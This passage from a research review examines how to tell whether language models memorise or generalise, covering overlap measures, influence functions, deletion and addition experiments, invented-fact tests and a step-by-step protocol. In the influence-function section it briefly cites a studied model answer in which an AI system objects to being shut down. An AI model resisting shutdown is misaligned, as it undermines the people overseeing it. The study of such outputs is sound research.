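The formulas are too similar to be the main reason. For a given benchmark, the cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Yauney and colleagues used to measure differences in token frequency. Chung and Kim applied cross-entropy to single words and the BIG-bench comparison used pairs of tokens, but both measure how far the benchmark's vocabulary use departs from the corpus's.

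A more likely explanation is that the studies held different things fixed. Chung and Kim compared corpora on the same benchmark, so the questions were equally hard in every comparison. Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks for the same model, and tasks vary widely in difficulty. In Chung and Kim's results, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 65.9% on ARC Easy and 40.2% on HellaSwag, although the cross-entropies were almost identical (11.19 and 11.20). They warn against comparing the measure across benchmarks for this reason. Yauney and colleagues also asked a model whether Stack Exchange posts dated from before or after noon. The posts were about as similar to the Pile as those in the forum task, but the model did no better than guessing.

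The multilingual results fit this explanation better than they first appear to. Yauney and colleagues found a link when they translated the same task, but most of it came from the gap between English and the other languages. They noted that their measure couldn't make fine distinctions among the less similar languages. Chung and Kim found no consistent link across languages, but they compared only non-English languages, and one of their two tests used different questions in each language.

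Differences in difficulty between questions may also explain why similarity failed to predict accuracy within a task.

### Counting pairs of related phrases

A question and its answer can each use common words that seldom appear together. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore counted pairs of phrases, one from a task's inputs and one from its outputs. They used embeddings to pick out pairs with related meanings, such as a phrase and its translation, and counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. From the counts they estimated

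probability of output phrase given input phrase = documents with both ÷ documents with the input phrase

If "capital of france" occurred in 1,000 documents and 400 of them also contained "paris", the estimate would be 0.4. Wang and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that Pythia models, with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, assigned to the output phrases. They call this correlation "distributional memorization".

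It was strongest for TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU, it was generally stronger for subjects that depend on knowledge than for those that depend on reasoning, and it fell as models grew. It was not significant for translation or GSM8K.

Performance nonetheless tended to rise with the number of phrase pairs on all four tasks, at least in the larger models. On translation, output was better where there was more relevant pretraining text, even though the model's probabilities didn't follow the phrase counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned transferable translation skills from that text. The rise in performance therefore need not come from recall. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which left little ability to explain. A missing correlation also doesn't prove generalisation,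 since a model could recall material that the chosen phrases don't capture.

### Do the most influential texts share the answer's tokens?

All the measures so far start from the text. Influence functions start from the model, and estimate how much more or less probable an answer would become if a given text were added to the training data. Leaving out a scaling constant, the influence of a text on an answer is

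influence = *g*<sub>answer</sub> · *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>text</sub>

Here *g*<sub>text</sub> is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the text more probable, and *g*<sub>answer</sub> is the corresponding direction for the answer. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how quickly the loss changes as the parameters move in each direction. The influence is positive if learning the text would make the answer more probable. An influence of 0.1 means that learning the text would multiply the answer's probability by e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.11. For large models, researchers have to approximate *H*.

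Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the most influential texts often shared short token sequences with the question or answer and little else. For a word problem about selling hair clips, one such text was a legal document about clips on an elevator cable. For the same problem in the largest model, a highly influential text worked out the average number of friends in a group, which requires similar arithmetic. For an answer in which an AI system objects to being shut down, the smallest model's top 20 texts all shared short token sequences with the exchange. The largest model's top texts shared few tokens with it but dealt with survival or farewell.

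Larger models still used texts with the same words. For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, the top 100 texts often contained the answer at every model size. For famous quotations, all of the top 100 contained nearly the same passage. Token overlap may therefore remain useful for recall questions even when it does little to explain how a large model solves a problem.

Word order also mattered. Grosse and colleagues made up the claim that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and measured the influence of different wordings of it. Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last, but putting the name first greatly reduced it, even though the tokens were the same. This fits the failures on reversed facts that Lampinen and colleagues later found in a fine-tuned model.

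In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between facts and reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for mathematical questions. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers, and many of the top documents gave the formula or code for calculating a slope.

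Questions on the same task also look alike, so shared wording might have caused that pattern. Ruis and colleagues tested this with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation. But they examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed more influential texts that did contain the answers.

Later work gives some support to the pattern by model size. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the top texts for a 2.8-billion-parameter model shared many tokens with the answer. However, the search covered only 400 texts, and the paper describes its results on that model as poor. *Concept Influence* (2026) warns that standard influence functions often return texts that are similar only in syntax or in some other unwanted way.

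Influence scores are themselves uncertain. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested them more directly by training small models with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The texts that influence functions picked out were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training texts, including influence functions, embeddings and word overlap, and found little agreement between types.

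Word matching still has an advantage for finding texts that state a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was better at finding them than influence methods were for an 8-billion-parameter model. These texts were not always the ones that most affected the model's answer, though the two sets became more alike as models improved. A word search can therefore show that the training data contained an answer, but not that the model learned it from the texts found.

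## Which experiments can separate memorisation from generalisation?

The most useful experiments keep the test questions fixed and measure accuracy when a model is trained with and without the examples it might be recalling. A binned analysis, which groups test questions by their overlap with the training data, can't isolate the effect of those examples because each bin contains different questions.

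### The same questions, different training data

Suppose a model gets 82% of 400 high-overlap questions right and 65% of the low-overlap ones. A researcher deletes the training examples closest to the high-overlap questions and trains the model again from the same starting point. It now gets 78% of the high-overlap questions right. The 17-point gap between the bins then has two parts:

82 − 65 = (82 − 78) + (78 − 65)

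Deleting the examples removed 4 of the 17 points. The other 13 must have another cause, such as easier questions or similar examples that the deletion missed.

Keeping the questions fixed also makes the estimate more precise. If 30 of the 400 answers changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, the standard error of the 4-point drop is

√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400

or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.2. If the 82% and the 78% had come from two separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the interval would run from −1.5 to 9.5.

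Retraining a model will change some of its answers, because the training set is smaller or the examples come in a different order. The researcher therefore needs a second comparison, with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

### Adding data that should teach a skill

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Hartill and colleagues added training examples instead of deleting them. They trained two versions of BART on a mixture of question-answering datasets, and also trained one version on two synthetic numerical reasoning datasets. One of these datasets contains short passages about American football, with questions such as who had the fewest field goal yards. The other contains bare expressions such as "argmin(undergrass 11952 bussu 3315)?", where the answer is "bussu", the word with the smaller number.

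They tested both versions on seven datasets that neither had trained on. The added data should help with DROP, which asks numerical questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and with DROP-CS, which contains slightly altered DROP questions. ROPES might also benefit, because its questions often ask which of two things is higher or lower. There was no particular reason to expect a gain on the other four.

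Hartill and colleagues looked for test questions with no close match in the tuning data. They measured the similarity between a test question and a training example as the average of two cosine similarities between embeddings, one for the questions (including any passage) and one for the answers, multiplied by 100. To choose a cut-off, they read the ten most similar pairs below each candidate value and chose 60, where they found no pair that would give the answer away. They also dropped any question whose answer shared a word with the answer of its nearest training example. This left 652 of 3,277 questions in DROP and 197 of 1,688 in ROPES.

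The table gives scores on the remaining questions, averaged over three training runs. The scores are F1 for the first four datasets and accuracy for the others.

| Test set | Questions | Without added data | With added data | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 652 | 41.7 | 45.5 | +0.5 to +7.0 |
| DROP-CS | 110 | 38.5 | 42.2 | −3.6 to +10.9 |
| ROPES | 197 | 41.9 | 52.6 | +4.8 to +16.7 |
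| NewsQA | 759 | 53.4 | 51.4 | −5.8 to +1.8 |
| PIQA | 588 | 60.3 | 60.4 | −4.8 to +4.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 129 | 60.7 | 61.0 | −10.2 to +10.8 |
| QASC | 99 | 36.4 | 33.7 | −9.9 to +4.5 |

The gains on DROP and ROPES are statistically significant. Hartill and colleagues report relative improvements of 9.0% and 25.7%, which correspond to 3.8 and 10.7 points. No other change is significant, although the intervals for CommonsenseQA and QASC are too wide to rule out a sizeable effect.

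On the full DROP set, the added data raised the score by 6.3 points, 2.5 more than on the less similar questions. This difference doesn't show that the extra gain came from memorisation, because the two gains are again measured on different sets of questions. The less similar questions were not harder for the original model, which scored 41.7 on them and 40.2 on the whole set.

The experiment is good evidence that the added data taught the model something it could apply to new questions. Hartill and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show what the model learned, though they think numerical reasoning is the intuitive explanation. A cruder possibility is that the model became better at picking one of the options named in a passage, which would help with many ROPES questions. The DROP result also excludes every question with a numerical answer, because answers such as 1 or 2 are so common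 in the training data that the similarity filter would have discarded a disproportionate number of these questions.

The filter has other limits. It checks for shared answer words only in the nearest training example, because checking every example would have eliminated too many questions. It also can't identify when a similar training example led the model to a wrong answer, so Hartill and colleagues could not say why scores on NewsQA and QASC fell slightly. Embeddings also sometimes produce odd neighbours. For a question whose answer is "blunderbuss", the nearest remaining example was the one about "bussu".

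### Removing the nearest examples

*To See is Not to Master* is a useful template for deletion experiments because it includes the random comparison. The researchers had language models write 20,000 programming tasks with solutions for ndonnx, a software library the models did not know, then fine-tuned the models on these tasks. They tested the models on 169 tasks written by people.

They then removed the training tasks that most resembled the test tasks, about 8% of the data. They removed a task if its solution used exactly the same set of library functions as a test solution, or if its description or solution was among the 5% most similar by embedding. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the models solved in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

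| Training data | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, one attempt | Five attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, one attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 35.4 | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| All 20,000 tasks | 48.0 | 62.8 | 32.3 | 50.6 |
| Most similar tasks removed | 46.6 | 57.8 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Same number removed at random | 46.8 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Tasks for a different library | 23.6 | 34.7 | 12.7 | 24.3 |

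Removing the most similar tasks lowered Qwen's score with five attempts by 4.9 points, but removing tasks at random lowered it by 4.3. Without the random comparison, the first drop would be easy to mistake for evidence of copying.

The models gained nothing from tasks for a different library, even though those tasks had a similar format. That training set was smaller, at 6,000 tasks, but size can't be the main reason, because a third model gained about 17 points over five attempts from only 1,000 ndonnx tasks. The models therefore needed examples that used the right library, but not the examples closest to the test.

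The removal could have missed some dependence on similar tasks. It covered only the 5% of training tasks most similar to any test task, so a test task kept its nearest neighbour if that neighbour fell outside the 5%. The scores also average over all 169 test tasks, so if 20 of them lost a useful neighbour and their accuracy fell by 10 points, the overall score would fall by just 1.2 points. An effect of that size would be hard to detect, because repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.5 points.

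In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompt overlap explained the high scores of models tuned on their data. The data paired about 250,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, with newly generated responses. Of the 805 test prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, 24% had an exact copy in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 39% had a close match in wording. For WildBench, another test, the figures were 0.2% and 2%.

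One study removed every training prompt whose overlap score with a test prompt, based on shared 13-character sequences, was at least 0.8. It then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80,000 of the remaining examples. The resulting models still did better than models tuned on four other datasets. The best one had an AlpacaEval win rate of 69.6%, compared with 35.9% for the best model tuned on the other datasets. Copied prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

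The experiment can't show how much the copied prompts contributed, because the training set also shrank by two thirds and there was no comparison with random deletion. The best model's AlpacaEval win rate, originally 72.9%, had a relative drop of 4.5%. Its WildBench score had a relative drop of 3.8%, from 54.1 to 52.1, although hardly any WildBench prompts had a match to remove. This suggests that most of the drop on both tests came from having less data. The filter would also have missed reworded and translated prompts.

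Removing similar training examples can even raise a score. Hartill and colleagues describe removing near-duplicates from another BART model's training data in earlier work. The model improved on test questions that shared words with the removed examples but had different answers, as one would expect if it had been copying answers from them.

### Comparing texts of equal difficulty

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare items that are equally difficult but differ in overlap. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* does this for verbatim recall. The researchers fine-tuned models on a million 128-token passages and counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded passages that the model could complete before fine-tuning.

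Some passages are easier to learn than others, whatever else is in the dataset. The researchers measured this by the pretrained model's loss on the passage and how far that loss fell after a single training step on the passage alone. They matched each memorised passage with at least five that the model had not memorised, with both measures within about 10% of those for the memorised passage where possible.

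The researchers counted how often each passage's eight-token runs occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In a collection of mathematical web pages, among passages that Pythia 1.4B learned quickly, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for their matches. In a collection of chatbot conversations, among passages learned at a moderate rate, the medians were about 5,100 and 105. Enron emails were an exception, with lower counts for memorised passages than for their matches in three of the four groups. The researchers think this is because so many emails contain the same headers and disclaimers. When they counted 32-token runs instead, the memorised emails also had higher counts than their matches.

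Matching removes only the differences that researchers measure, so the memorised passages could still differ from the others in some way that loss doesn't capture. The method would still transfer easily from recitation to test questions. A researcher could pair high-overlap and low-overlap questions that are similar in length and equally hard for the pretrained model, then compare how much fine-tuning helps with each.

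In the same study, researchers used a classifier to rank passages by how likely the model was to memorise them, then removed the top 10% before fine-tuning. For a collection of computer code, this reduced the share of passages memorised from 3.7% to 1.9%, while random removal left it almost unchanged. Perplexity on new text of the same kind rose by at most 1.6% across five datasets. The fall in memorisation is partly automatic, since a model can't memorise passages it never sees. The small change in perplexity is more informative because it suggests that the models did not need those passages to predict new text well.

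### Invented facts

A model can't have learned an invented fact in pretraining, so testing it on invented facts rules out pretraining as the source of a correct answer. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and describe them in news articles, blog posts and other styles. They also had it write questions about the documents, and kept only the questions it could not answer without seeing the relevant document.

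In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on ordinary web text mixed with documents covering two thirds of a set of events. It then answered multiple-choice questions with four options about all the events, including the third that were absent from its training data. None of the questions appeared in the training data.

| Questions about | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
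|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Events held out of training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model gained 13.4 points on events in the fictional documents and almost as much on held-out events it had never encountered, so most of the gain must have come from something other than learning facts from the documents. Without the held-out events, the gain would have looked like clear evidence that the model had learned those facts. A model trained only on the web text did not improve, so the fictional documents were responsible in some way.

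Flaws in the questions explain part of the gain. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, often where it made no sense, as in a question about who discovered something. The model went from wrong to right on 183 held-out questions, and it had first chosen "Western and Eastern" on 54 of them. The model may have learned what a plausible answer looks like in this kind of story. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that the documents about different events have more in common than they intended.

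Shared words did not explain which held-out questions the model learned to answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the questions that the model newly got right after training and compared the documents behind those about trained events with the documents behind those about held-out events. The Jaccard similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.37 for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

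In another experiment, models trained on structured lists of the facts instead of the documents reached a training loss of almost zero, but their accuracy on the questions improved less than with any other version of the data. A model can therefore memorise text almost perfectly and still be poor at using the facts in it.

### Accuracy before copying begins

Mathematical problems allow a different approach, because a problem usually has one correct answer but many solutions. If a model reaches the answer by steps that differ from the training solution, it is probably not reciting that solution. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to study models during fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH.

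After each pass through the data, they measured how often the model got each training problem right, and the perplexity of the training solution. They treated a solution as memorised once its perplexity fell to a threshold *p* or below. For a given problem, accuracy before memorisation after pass *m* is

min(highest accuracy in any pass up to *m* with perplexity above *p*, accuracy in pass *m*)

Suppose *p* is 1.3 and a model's accuracy on one problem is 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 over three passes, with perplexities of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1. The third pass doesn't count towards the highest accuracy because its perplexity is below *p*, which means the model has memorised the solution, so the problem scores 0.7. On another problem with the same perplexities, the accuracies are 0, 0.1 and 1.0, so the score is 0.1. The model ends with perfect accuracy on both problems, but before it memorised the solutions,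 it could solve only the first with any reliability.

Averaged over the training set, this score explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Kang and colleagues found this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with various learning rates, numbers of passes and amounts of data. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since several models came close to 100% on the training problems but differed widely on the test.

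These figures somewhat overstate how well the score predicts test accuracy, because Kang and colleagues chose *p* to give the best prediction. When they set *p* for Llama on GSM8K using one to three training runs, or half of the test questions, the score still predicted the remaining results well.

They also tried a simple test that needs no retraining. They made the model begin its solution with "First" or "We know that", since a model that can solve the problem should be able to continue from either phrase. Accuracy dropped substantially, especially on problems where it was low before memorisation.

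The score has a narrower use than a deletion experiment. It requires solutions with several steps and copies of the model saved during training. It describes training problems, so it can't be used to identify which test answers came from memory. A model could also have seen a different solution to the same problem in pretraining, so a correct answer with unfamiliar steps might still be recall.

### A protocol

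A researcher who has the tuning data can combine these methods with the checks from earlier sections. The first five steps require no retraining.

1. Report the number of questions, the accuracy and a confidence interval for each overlap bin, along with an interval for the difference between the lowest and highest bins. This supports a claim that accuracy does or does not vary with overlap on this test. It supports no claim about why.

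2. Calculate the score of a copy baseline, using a similarity measure that has not been trained on the task. If the model does much better, the researcher can claim that copying the nearest answer does not account for its whole score. If the two scores are close, this step can't separate copying from a learned rule.

3. Split each bin by label match. If accuracy rises with overlap when the labels match and falls when they differ, the researcher can claim that the results fit a model that leans on its nearest examples. Someone should check the labels of the close mismatches first.

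4. Compare high-overlap and low-overlap questions of similar length and difficulty. The pretrained model's accuracy before fine-tuning is one measure of difficulty. The researcher can calculate the gap within each group of similar questions and then average the gaps. If a gap remains, the researcher can claim that the measured differences in length and difficulty do not explain it.

5. Search the tuning data for paraphrases, translations and problems with the same solution, and read a sample of the matches. The search should cover many neighbours of each question, not only the nearest. If it finds nothing, the researcher can claim that the searched data contain no duplicates of the kinds it can detect. The claim does not cover the pretraining data, and it leaves open how far any skill reaches.

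6. Remove the neighbours and retrain. For each high-overlap question, delete every training example above a chosen similarity, including any paraphrases from the previous step. Delete the same number at random from another copy of the data. Train several models on each version and compare them on the questions that lost neighbours, instead of on the whole test.

If deleting close matches changes accuracy no more than random deletion does, and the interval for the difference is narrow, the researcher can claim that the model does not need them to answer these questions. If accuracy falls further than with random deletion, the model did depend on the deleted examples, but it may have learned a method from them instead of storing their answers. Splitting the results by whether the deleted examples had the same answer as the test question helps distinguish these two explanations. A model that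 copies should get worse on questions whose deleted neighbours had the same answer and better on those whose neighbours had a different one, whereas a model that had learned a method should get worse on both.
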